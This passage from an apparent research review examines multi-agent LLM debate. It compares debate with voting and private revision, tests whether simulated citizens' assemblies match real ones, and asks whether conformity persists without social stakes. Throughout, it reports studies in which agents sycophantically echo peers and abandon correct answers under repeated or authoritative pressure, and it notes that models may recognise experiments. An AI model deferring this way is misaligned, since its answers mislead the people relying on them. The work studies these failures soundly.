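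Another model, GPT-5-mini, measured sycophancy by reading the transcripts and scoring each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it echoed its peers without reasoning independently. On common-sense questions, agents abandoned right answers more often in the settings where they scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation is built in, because the scoring instructions tell GPT-5-mini to look for changes of answer that match a peer's, and an agent must change its answer to abandon a right one.

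A better test is to vary how agreeable the agents are. Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Two Qwen agents answered between 82.0 and 83.9 per cent of common-sense questions correctly, depending on the instructions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Accuracy varied most, by 5.9 percentage points, when Qwen debated Llama on harder exam questions.

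Agreeableness therefore does some harm, but even extreme instructions changed accuracy by only a few points. The instructions may not have changed the agents' behaviour much, and agents may also give up right answers for reasons other than a tendency to please.

### Voting, and thinking again alone

Yao and colleagues' three-agent panels sometimes beat a single agent by a good margin. Three copies of Qwen answered 72 per cent of the exam questions correctly, and a single copy answered 66 per cent. But three agents can do better than one just by voting, so the higher score does not show that the discussion helped.

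In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects on seven sets of questions. They used five copies of a small model and tried three forms of debate at three lengths.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting was more accurate on average for both models, without any discussion. For Qwen, the gap came from a single set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and this form of debate 76 per cent. On the other six sets, the two averages were almost equal, at about 73 per cent. Debate did better than voting on some sets, including common-sense questions for Qwen.

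Another alternative is to let each agent reconsider alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared this with debate in teams of ten copies of one model, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions were difficult exam questions and maths problems with awkward numbers. In both conditions, agents saw their own previous answer and were asked to revise it, but in the debates they also saw their peers' answers and reasons. In a third condition, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' responses.

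Debate was no more accurate than reconsidering alone, and sometimes less accurate, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In some settings, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two peers. However, the debates did not fully test argument, because agents saw each peer's reasoning cut to about 140 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

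Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that team votes scored up to 32 percentage points below a baseline that counts a group as right whenever any member has the answer. They take this as a sign that teams discarded right answers. But the baseline also counts lucky guesses, so ten agents guessing at random among four options would score 94 per cent on it.

### Why debate might leave accuracy where it was

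Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate performs poorly against voting. In a simple version of their model, each of five identical agents has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each agent draws a ball at random, gives that answer and puts the ball back, so it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. It then adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer it heard, including its own.

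On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn will on average hold

(6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 60 per cent

right balls, exactly as before. In a particular debate the share can change. If all five answers are right it rises to 11 in 15, or 73 per cent, and if only one is right it falls to 7 in 15, or 47 per cent. Choi and colleagues prove that these gains and losses balance in every round. If *p*ₜ is an agent's chance of answering correctly after round *t*, then

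expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ.

Debate is neither helpful nor harmful on average, and mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The outcome is still path-dependent, because the same agents can end up confident in different answers on different runs, depending on which answers happened to come up in the first round.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Agents answer at random in proportion to their beliefs, and they count the answers they hear, giving each the same weight whether or not it is right and however well it is argued. The agents that each agent listens to must also have, on average, the same chance of being right as that agent. This is true of identical copies that all hear one another.

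Counting every answer equally leaves out the reason debate was supposed to be useful, which is that sound arguments should persuade people more than bad ones. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers gains nothing on average unless right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, not that arguments are useless. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if right answers were no more persuasive.

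Debate can make a group less accurate even when it leaves each member's accuracy unchanged. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 such agents is right 98 per cent of the time. If the agents instead debate until they all agree, and each is still right 60 per cent of the time, the group is also right only 60 per cent of the time, however many members it has.

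Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that stopped agents from changing a right answer once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71 to 83 per cent, but the rule is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, reached 75 per cent, slightly less than an immediate vote.

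### Collapses and corrections

Debate can change which questions a group gets right while barely changing its overall accuracy. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debate 200 exam questions. The copies' first answers gave a correct majority on 152 questions. Debate made the group wrong on 6 of these and right on 5 of the other 48, so accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent.

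Li and colleagues' main data cover 14 models and 6,925 debates in homogeneous panels, where every agent runs on the same model. The debates include 253 collapses, in which a correct majority became wrong. Keeping the first majority in every debate would have prevented 251 of these collapses but lost 804 corrections. Debate therefore produced 553 more correct answers than an immediate vote would have, a gain of about 8 percentage points.

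This is some of the best evidence for debate, though it needs qualification. Ties went to the answer that came first alphabetically. In a subset the researchers checked, this rule decided about a tenth of the majorities, so some corrections probably resolved a tie instead of overturning a real majority. A vote among three agents is also weaker than one among Choi and colleagues' five, which leaves more mistakes for debate to correct. And some of the corrections might have happened if the agents had just thought again.

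Li and colleagues compared debate with private revision in eleven setups, using models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem at length before answering. Starting from the same first answers, agents that debated ended with more right answers than agents that revised privately. Bertalanič and Fortuna found no such advantage with small models that did not reason in this way, so the value of peers probably depends on what agents can do with the arguments they read. Even in reasoning mode, debate in every setup changed some right answers to wrong ones as well as correcting some wrong ones.

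The risk of collapse also varied greatly between models. The single DeepSeek model in the main data lost none of its correct majorities, while six Qwen models lost an average of 25 per cent and the worst lost 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama's panels lost correct majorities about four times as often (8.5 per cent against 2.2 per cent). How often a model revises its answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it revises them for the worse.

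### What happens with no peers at all

An agent in a debate may change its answer because a peer gave a good argument, because most of its peers disagreed, or just because someone asked again. Only the first two causes involve other agents, but all three look the same in most debates.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate conformity from other reasons for changing an answer, using five copies of GPT-4o. They took 1,040 exam questions on which the copies initially disagreed, which gave 5,200 first answers. Each copy then reconsidered the same first answer three times: once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasons.

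| What happened | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| It kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| It kept its answer both times, but adopted a peer's after also seeing the reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

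In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and the remaining 143 fitted none of these patterns.

With no peers involved, 37 per cent of the answers changed. Seeing the peers' answers raised this share to 47 per cent, and seeing their reasons as well raised it to 51. Without the no-peer condition, all 51 points would have seemed to come from debate, although peers added only about 14.

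Comparing totals like this can hide some influence, because peers may also stop an agent from making a change it would have made alone. Hao and colleagues' stricter measure counts only agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 29 per cent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without reasons. Even this figure may be too high, since an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try. On another set of questions, two answers to the same request differed 22 per cent of the time with no peers involved.

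The rate of instability varies between models. On the main set of exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers without peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. The rate also varies with the wording of the request. On the other set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9 per cent of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 17 per cent when asked to reconsider.

The last row of the table is the closest case to persuasion by argument, since these agents changed their answers only after they saw reasons. They switched from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, so there is little sign here that good reasons persuaded them more than bad ones.

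A fairer comparison accounts for which answers the agents could adopt from their peers. Among agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49 per cent had no peer with the right one. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose own answers had similar support from peers. When at least one peer was right and agents saw the reasons, 40 per cent of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 32 per cent of the right agents switched to a peer's wrong one. When they saw only the answers, the figures were 33 and 24 per cent. Right answers therefore had an advantage, contrary to the assumption in Choi and colleagues' theorem, but the advantage was no larger when agents could read the reasons.

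The number of peers with the right answer mattered a good deal more. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers to control how many were right. The agents' accuracy was 6 per cent when none of the four peers was right, 14 per cent when one was, 61 per cent when two were and 89 per cent when three were.

Debate did not make the group's vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. On the disputed questions, reading peers' answers and reasons raised individual accuracy to 46 per cent, compared with 42 per cent after reconsidering alone. But across all 4,900 questions in the study, the vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time either way, because debate produced 107 new right majorities and 107 new wrong ones.

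### Conforming to a sentence

If agents conform to please their peers, removing the peers should reduce conformity. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six lines of text and answered again. In the main version, each line stated the same wrong answer, in the form "The answer is B", and named no speaker.

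| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

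Attributing the wrong answer to people did not make it more persuasive. Numbered people were less persuasive than no speaker, and named people had almost exactly the same effect. Only the panel of experts clearly increased the effect, by about 13 points. Most of the effect came from repeating the answer, but when the repeated answer was not one of the options, the models abandoned only 15 per cent of their right answers.

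The models also followed right answers. When the six lines stated the right answer without naming a speaker, 63 per cent of the wrong answers became right. So the models were not especially drawn to error, and their behaviour looks more like informational than normative influence, since they had nobody to please. But six copies of one sentence contain no more evidence than one, so a verdict that changes because of the repetition fails the working test. Hu and Qu found that repeating a wrong answer could be more persuasive than attributing it to several different speakers, although several speakers would normally be better evidence.

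The experiment does not show that social influence on these models is negligible. A model may treat an unattributed statement as coming from the user, whom its makers trained it to help, so removing the named speaker may not remove every source it could defer to. In the main version, the wrong answer was the one to which the model had given the second-highest probability, which made it a little easier to accept. When Hu and Qu chose a wrong answer at random instead, the models still abandoned 61 per cent of their right answers. The models also had no chance to reason before answering again, whereas agents in a debate normally write out their reasons.

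### Deciding before reasoning

Writing out reasons may help less than one would expect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5 9B agents that went on to change their answers, this immediate answer already matched the eventual one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when agents reconsidered without peers. The two other small models showed the same pattern, at 52 versus 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 versus 13 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B.

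In about half of the cases or more, then, an agent that had read its peers' messages changed its answer before it wrote the reasoning that appeared to explain the change. The agent may still have used the peers' arguments, because a model processes a message as it reads it. When Batra and colleagues separated each peer's reasoning from its final answer, the reasoning had more influence. But an agent's account of why a peer convinced it is weak evidence that it checked the peer's argument.

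Batra and colleagues also found that three rounds of debate among three copies of a model were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on first answers for two of the models, while the gain for the third was too small to be certain. But groups were unanimously wrong 3 to 7 percentage points more often after debate than after the agents had reconsidered separately. Debate can therefore make a group slightly more accurate while making its unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. In longer debates, the three agents' answers ended up worth about as much as one independent opinion, while the answers of agents that worked alone stayed more independent.

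### Debates about opinions

An assembly choosing an AI's goals would mostly discuss questions without a known answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 such questions about politics and society, each with a fixed set of options. Committees of two or three agents first gave their views separately and then replied to one another. Some committees used one model, some used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some used models from different developers.

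With each reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now favoured, but the other agents saw only the reply. Qian asked for friendly replies that looked for common ground, neutral ones, or hostile ones that tested the other agent's position.

The agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies, depending on the committee, but in only 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Tone had much less effect on which option they finally favoured. In 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, an agent favoured the same option in its last reply as at the start of the debate.

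The committees' transcripts showed far more agreement in the friendly debates, though few agents had changed their position. Some smaller changes did occur. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B often went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier statement while still favouring the same option.

It is hard to say whether this stability is a strength, because without a right answer nobody can tell whether the agents resisted pressure or failed to respond to good arguments. Some probably agreed from the start and had no reason to change their answers. Each agent also saw its own earlier answer when it replied, which may have encouraged consistency.

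None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available in late 2026. Hao and colleagues' main experiment used GPT-4o, from 2024, and several of the others used only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The GPT-5.6 models in Qian's committees were the strongest tested, but newer models were already stronger. Most of the evidence that agents abandon right answers therefore comes from weaker models, as Qian's committees debated questions whose answers nobody could verify.

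## Simulated citizens' assemblies compared with real ones

To test whether agents who discuss a contested policy change their minds as people do, researchers have built agents to stand in for members of real deliberating groups and compared the results. Debates about exam questions can show how often agents abandon right answers, but they can't show this. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes start-ups that build "digital twins" of individuals and whole populations to predict how they behave. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition would have to make a much harder prediction of the same kind, about what people would come to think after talking to one another for a very long time.

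### A Korean poll about nuclear reactors

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers of this deliberative poll surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session of discussion. Undecided members fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel in the first survey to 3.3 per cent in the last. The balance between the two sides hardly changed. Among people who chose a side, the share in favour of resuming went from 57.0 per cent to 59.3 and then 59.2.

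In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 agents from records of the first survey, sampled to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's views on the reactors. Each agent answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. It then talked with five other agents for three rounds and gave a final answer. The researchers repeated this with six models, and also ran a version in which agents wrote the same number of contributions but saw only their own.

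| Share in favour of resuming (%) | First survey | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

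All the models except Claude-Haiku-5.5 started with opinions that differed from the panel's by more than chance would explain. After reading the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen came close to the panel's 59.3 per cent support for resuming construction, but their support had fallen while the panel's had risen. By the end, all six models had a majority for halting construction, and their support for resuming it was 10 to 29 points below the panel's.

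When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume, so they did not simply lack information about the outcome. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel and moved three further away.

The last comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three turns to speak. But limited discussion can't explain why the agents failed to reproduce the results of the first survey, which came before any information. The models did, however, correctly identify the keener group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points. They were much worse at estimating how keen each group was, with average errors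 of 10 to 32 points.

### Different profiles, similar answers

Giving an agent more than five facts about a person may not help it predict that person's opinions. Jang and colleagues also gave 640 agents fuller profiles, including a short life story, and asked them eight questions about environmental policy and Korea's low birth rate. With no profile, GPT-6-sol's answers were on average 41 points from those in national surveys. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, and adding the life story left it at 31.

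The agents also differed too little from one another. The researchers compared pairs of agents of the same sex, age group, education and region on three environmental questions with eight or nine options. The two agents picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for pairs of real respondents matched in the same way. This is called persona collapse, where agents with different biographies give much the same answers because the same model produces them.

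Because of persona collapse, a larger simulated assembly would give a more precise estimate of the model's opinions but would not bring them closer to the public's.

### How much did the agents influence one another?

In further debates about the eight policies, Jang and colleagues grouped three supporters of each side together. After three rounds, 41 to 50 per cent of the agents had changed sides, depending on the model. A reader of the transcripts would naturally assume that other agents had persuaded them.

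But when agents saw only their own earlier contributions, 39 to 44 per cent still changed sides. For five of the six models, the final balance in these groups differed on average by less than half an agent from that in groups whose agents could read one another's contributions. Repeating the survey without any contributions in between changed 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups near an even split. Much of the movement therefore seems to come from agents' own writing.

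Peers did have some influence. Individual groups ended up further from their solitary counterparts than two solitary runs did from each other. The difference was mostly on whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts, the only question on which GPT-6-sol's agents were closely divided at the start.

Some groups reversed a unanimous view. In one, six GPT-6-luna agents all preferred improving school curricula to expanding childcare, but three rounds later they all preferred expanding childcare. Group polarisation would have strengthened their original preference. The agents appear to have returned to a position that the model favours whatever profile it is given, although there were at most four such groups per question.

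A one-line reminder of their own survey answer, given before their first contribution, reduced the share of agents who changed sides from 40–49 per cent to 0–15 per cent. In the reactor simulation, telling agents how their respondents had really answered the first survey brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mainly because agents took whichever side they were told was theirs.

They also gave each agent an argument against its current view of the reactors and varied only its label. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93 per cent of the time when the argument was labelled as their own last contribution, 75 per cent when it was unattributed, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. All six models gave the argument less weight when it was attributed to a participant than when it was unattributed.

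Choi and colleagues found the opposite on questions with known answers, where agents deferred to their peers. Agents playing citizens may treat disagreement as normal, and an agent that sees an argument under its own name may simply stay consistent with it. Either way, the argument was the same each time, so opinions that change with the label fail the working test.

### Replaying groups that argued about a puzzle

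An assembly can also be unrepresentative because it agrees too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of online groups, usually of about four people, discussing the Wason card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is the vowels and the odd numbers, since only those cards could break the rule.

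Shao replayed 100 groups, with one agent per person. In the main version, each agent started with its person's first answer, was told to defend it and was reminded of it every turn. Without this setup, the models would have solved the puzzle much more often than people do, and any improvement would have shown only that they were good at puzzles. The main runs used DeepSeek-V4-flash, in either chat or reasoning mode, and a further check used Qwen3-14B.

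| | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in full agreement, all 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| Groups in full agreement, the 45 groups where every person posted | 51% | 85% | 96% |
| Groups whose members became more accurate on average | 41% | 61% | 85% |
| Members who never posted a message | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Shao's preregistered main test compared how often agents and people reached full agreement across all 100 groups. The agents' rate was higher by 62 percentage points in chat mode and 72 in reasoning mode. But much of this gap comes from silent people. The records keep the last answer a person selected, which may be out of date, while every agent had to give a final answer. One person who stopped taking part could therefore prevent a human group from counting as unanimous.

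Among the 45 groups in which every person posted, the gaps were 34 and 44 points. This is a better comparison, although Shao adopted it after seeing the results. Counting only submitted answers, in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps, which makes it less likely that the choice of groups created the effect.

The evidence that agents improved too often is weaker. The table counts only exactly right answers. With partial credit for choosing some of the right cards, the share of human groups that improved rises from 41 to 77 per cent. Groups running on Qwen3-14B also improved slightly less often than human groups, at 38 per cent, although 66 per cent of them ended in full agreement.

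In reasoning mode, 84 per cent of groups agreed on the right answer. Shao then replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. Nearly 99 per cent of groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Their earlier success may have depended on knowing the familiar version of the puzzle.

Agents in the two modes also agreed for different reasons. Groups of chat agents reached full agreement 87 per cent of the time when they could see one another's messages, but only 31 per cent of the time when they couldn't. Seeing messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 5 to 32 per cent. Agents in reasoning mode agreed 91 per cent of the time without seeing any messages. They did not need to follow one another, because the same model usually solved the same puzzle in the same way.

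A small extra study by Shao had the opposite result. It used agents to replay a classroom discussion among 20 students, in five groups, about the ethics of using AI to hire people. The agents kept to their assigned opinions more than the students did and converged too little. Five groups are too few to establish a general difference between puzzles and moral questions, but the result is a reason not to correct simulated assemblies by assuming that they always agree too much.

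An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful picture of simulated groups. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), agents played Democrats or Republicans and estimated figures such as the unemployment rate. Twice, each agent saw the average estimate of four others from its own party and could revise its own. When groups of people had done this, their average error fell by an amount equal to 33 per cent of the true figure. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents also improved, but with instructions alone the largest reduction was 8 per cent, and it dropped to 1 per cent when the same agents had to reason step by step. After the researchers trained the model on people's answers to half of the questions, the reduction on those questions was 22 per cent. The agents exchanged only numbers and the model is now long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest,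 as an early sign that agents can move in the same direction as people but less far.

### Measuring manners and measuring reasons

Policy questions have no correct answers to check against, so researchers need other ways to judge a discussion. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, a program that simulates citizens' assemblies, and uses it for 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. In 660 control runs the agents only answered a survey twice, and in the other 1,320 they also talked for two rounds. Flechtner (2026) gives a fuller account in *The Deliberative Deficit*.

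The first measure, AQuA, is software that scores each contribution on qualities such as giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, the agents averaged 2.94 and people 2.98. The human figure comes from Europolis, a European deliberative poll, not from the 12 assemblies, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, by this measure the agents talked much as people do in a well-run discussion.

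The second measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, uses survey answers instead of transcripts. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as whether insurers have too much power, and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate. The index is

1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

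Suppose that Ann's and Bob's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 and their rankings 0.7. The gap is 0.1, so this pair scores 0.8. Ann and Carol disagree about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5, and they also score 0.8. A pair therefore scores high when they differ about policies to the same extent as they differ about the underlying considerations, whether or not they agree. If Ann and Bob shared the same concerns but wanted opposite policies, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.2, they would score −1, and discussion might help them discover why.

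The score does not measure whether the policy is wise. Five identical copies would score a perfect 1 before deliberating, because both correlations would be 1 for every pair. Flechtner therefore also measured how far apart participants' survey answers were.

Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies (95 per cent interval across topics, 0.026 to 0.196). Agents with explicit instructions about how to deliberate gained only 0.029 over the control (just below zero to 0.076), and agents simply told to deliberate gained less. The two intervals overlap. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. With 12 topics, this is only weak evidence that agents do worse where values conflict.

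The difference in diversity is much clearer. After discussion, the average distance between two participants' survey answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6 for people and rose from 6.5 to 6.8 for agents with the fuller instructions. Even groups that mixed models from different developers started at only about 9.5. Flechtner emphasises that people's answers converged while agents' answers diverged, but agents that start so close together have little room to converge.

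In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to add the missing diversity. He sorted real participants' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent a profile based on one cluster. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure. This may be partly because every cluster got one agent regardless of its size, so on energy policy, a view held by one participant had the same weight as a view held by 14.

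The more varied groups did no better on the index. In human assemblies, discussion brought people closer on considerations and even closer on policies, but the agents came closer only on considerations. Flechtner suggests that agents adjust their values to fit the policies they already prefer. That is possible, but the agents also had instructions to hold their assigned viewpoint consistently, which would discourage them from changing their rankings.

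### Why polite discussions can mislead

A person's thoughtful reply is usually some evidence that they have considered the other person's view. A language model can write such a reply to almost any opinion, whether or not the exchange affects its later survey answers.

Jang and colleagues found this in their transcripts. In some groups, 47 per cent of agents changed sides. In others none did, because the researchers had fixed the agents' positions at the start. The fixed groups scored higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2) and for responding to others (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1), and their agents more often gave reasons for both sides. They scored slightly lower only for appeals to the common good.

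Two language models did the scoring. When two of the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed fairly well on respect but poorly on how well speakers had justified their views. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but they still show that agents who never change their minds can produce a good transcript.

Readers also can't tell from a transcript whether its speakers started with the same opinions as the public. The simulated citizens could give sensible reasons for halting the reactors, listen politely to the other side and reach a verdict that the real panel had rejected.

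An assembly with sharper disagreements would not necessarily solve this. The preprint *Simulating Ideological Deadlock* describes 29 trials in which Gemini agents argued over an irreconcilable historical dispute under instructions not to compromise. Adding a mediator did not measurably increase complex thinking or reduce hostility, but the agents' language became less dominant. The preprint calls this resolving conflict by submission instead of synthesis.

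This evidence is weak because it comes from one dispute and one family of models, has not been peer reviewed, and relies on automated analysis of the agents' wording. Someone can sound less domineering without giving up a position. At most, the trials suggest that a discussion can become quieter without anyone finding a better answer.

### Finding arguments without predicting a verdict

Defenders of these simulations can accept most of this criticism. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) proposes using them to support rather than replace human judgement. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated discussion and see how it develops. During an epidemic, an official could get a transcript within minutes of how a travel ban would affect different groups, then ask real communities to comment on it.

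Such uses need much less from the agents than a forecast does. To predict that 59 per cent of a panel will support a reactor, a simulation has to get the whole distribution of opinion right, including how people influence one another. But if an agent points out that evacuation plans for a nearby city are unrealistic, a reader can check the claim without knowing how many citizens would have made it. A simulation that produces a good new argument is therefore useful even if its final vote doesn't predict how a real panel would vote.

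Jang and colleagues also see more promise in this use. Over three rounds, the number of distinct reasons a GPT-6-sol agent had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. But this count is cumulative, so it couldn't have fallen, and nobody compared the agents' reasons with those real citizens give. The researchers acknowledge that their human data cover opinions and not arguments, so they couldn't test how well the agents surface arguments.

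Persona collapse, where agents with different profiles mostly think alike, is a problem here too. The agents may keep repeating the arguments the model generates most readily and leave out those of people it represents badly. These omissions are hard to notice when reading the output. Flechtner reports that DelibSim's agents usually elaborated on a shared position and rarely defended incompatible ones. Asking agents for objections would help to some extent, but asking people who would live with the policy is a better way to find the missing arguments.

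Carlsmith treats his ghosts as advisers, so he could likewise use a good argument from an unrepresentative assembly and ignore the assembly's conclusion. Yudkowsky's AI would act on the conclusion, so the members of its assembly would have to represent people accurately from the start and change their minds for the same reasons those people would.

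## What language-model agents can show about idealised deliberators

Language-model agents often abandon right answers when their peers disagree, although they have no jobs to lose and no friends to disappoint. This suggests an argument about idealised assemblies:

1. Language-model agents yield to their peers more than the peers' reasons warrant.
2. These agents have no careers, friendships or fear of exclusion.
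3. So removing social stakes from a group of deliberators is not enough to remove conformity.

The conclusion would be bad news for anyone who hopes to get honest deliberation just by putting people somewhere safe.

### Do the agents yield too much?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions. Without pressure, the model gave each right answer a probability above 80 per cent. They then showed it three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer, with a statement that all three agreed. They presented nearly the same text as part of a user's message, as the model's own earlier replies, or as results from a software tool. In another version, they used deliberately weak, "almost nonsensical" arguments.

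| How the text reached the model | Yielded to persuasive arguments | Yielded to weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | 76% | 30% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 98% | 93% |
| As results from a tool | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The quality of the arguments made a big difference when they appeared in a user's message and very little when they appeared elsewhere. A tool's results might deserve more trust than a user's report, but the text was attributed to the same three models in every case. The verdict fails the working test because it changed with a feature that gives no reason for it, so the first premise is true of this model in this setting. However, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Kumarappan and Mujoo also measured yielding from the model's internal state, by checking whether that state had moved closer to the wrong answer than to the right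 one.

The way researchers design such experiments poses a broader challenge to the first premise. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies in which language-model agents simulate social behaviour, checking them against six rules. The rules require agents to have varied backgrounds, respond to one another instead of to a summary written by the researcher, remember what has happened, and not know what the experiment is testing. They also require prompts that do not dictate the result and a comparison with data on real people. About 91 per cent of the studies broke at least one rule, and only 14 satisfied all six.

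To test whether models recognised the experiments, the auditors showed the instructions to six models from 2026 and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly 65 per cent of the time overall and 84 per cent of the time for studies of conformity and peer influence. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce its result, but naming the experiment when asked does not show that the model did this.

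Some researchers asked for the effect in their prompts. In a simulation of fake news, the researchers told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. By the end, 56 per cent of the agents believed the fake news, compared with 33 per cent when the auditors removed the instruction.

The most relevant test was a rerun of Cho, Guntuku and Ungar's 2025 experiment on herding. They had told a model how many other agents chose each answer to a question. In the auditors' version, the model instead talked with other agents for four turns and had to work out what they thought. It switched to their answer less often, and in some configurations the herding disappeared.

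This shows that reported herding depends on the format, but not that the original effect was an artefact. The statement "Ten agents chose B" is clearer evidence than a conversation in which the listener has to guess what the others think, so even a rational listener would follow the conversation less readily. The rerun also used only one model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Many of the debate experiments avoid part of the auditors' objection because their agents read messages that other agents had actually written. Hao and colleagues also separated the effect of peers from that of simply reconsidering.

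But the first premise needs to specify a setting, because the same model can conform in one and not in another. Llama 3.1 8B showed no tendency to conform in the experiments reported in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), but yielded on three-quarters of Kumarappan and Mujoo's questions.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

As far as anyone knows, being sacked or snubbed doesn't matter to a language-model agent as it does to a person, so the second premise is true if it refers to actual stakes. But in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, five of the six models conformed more when the set-up included an evaluation, as people also tend to do.

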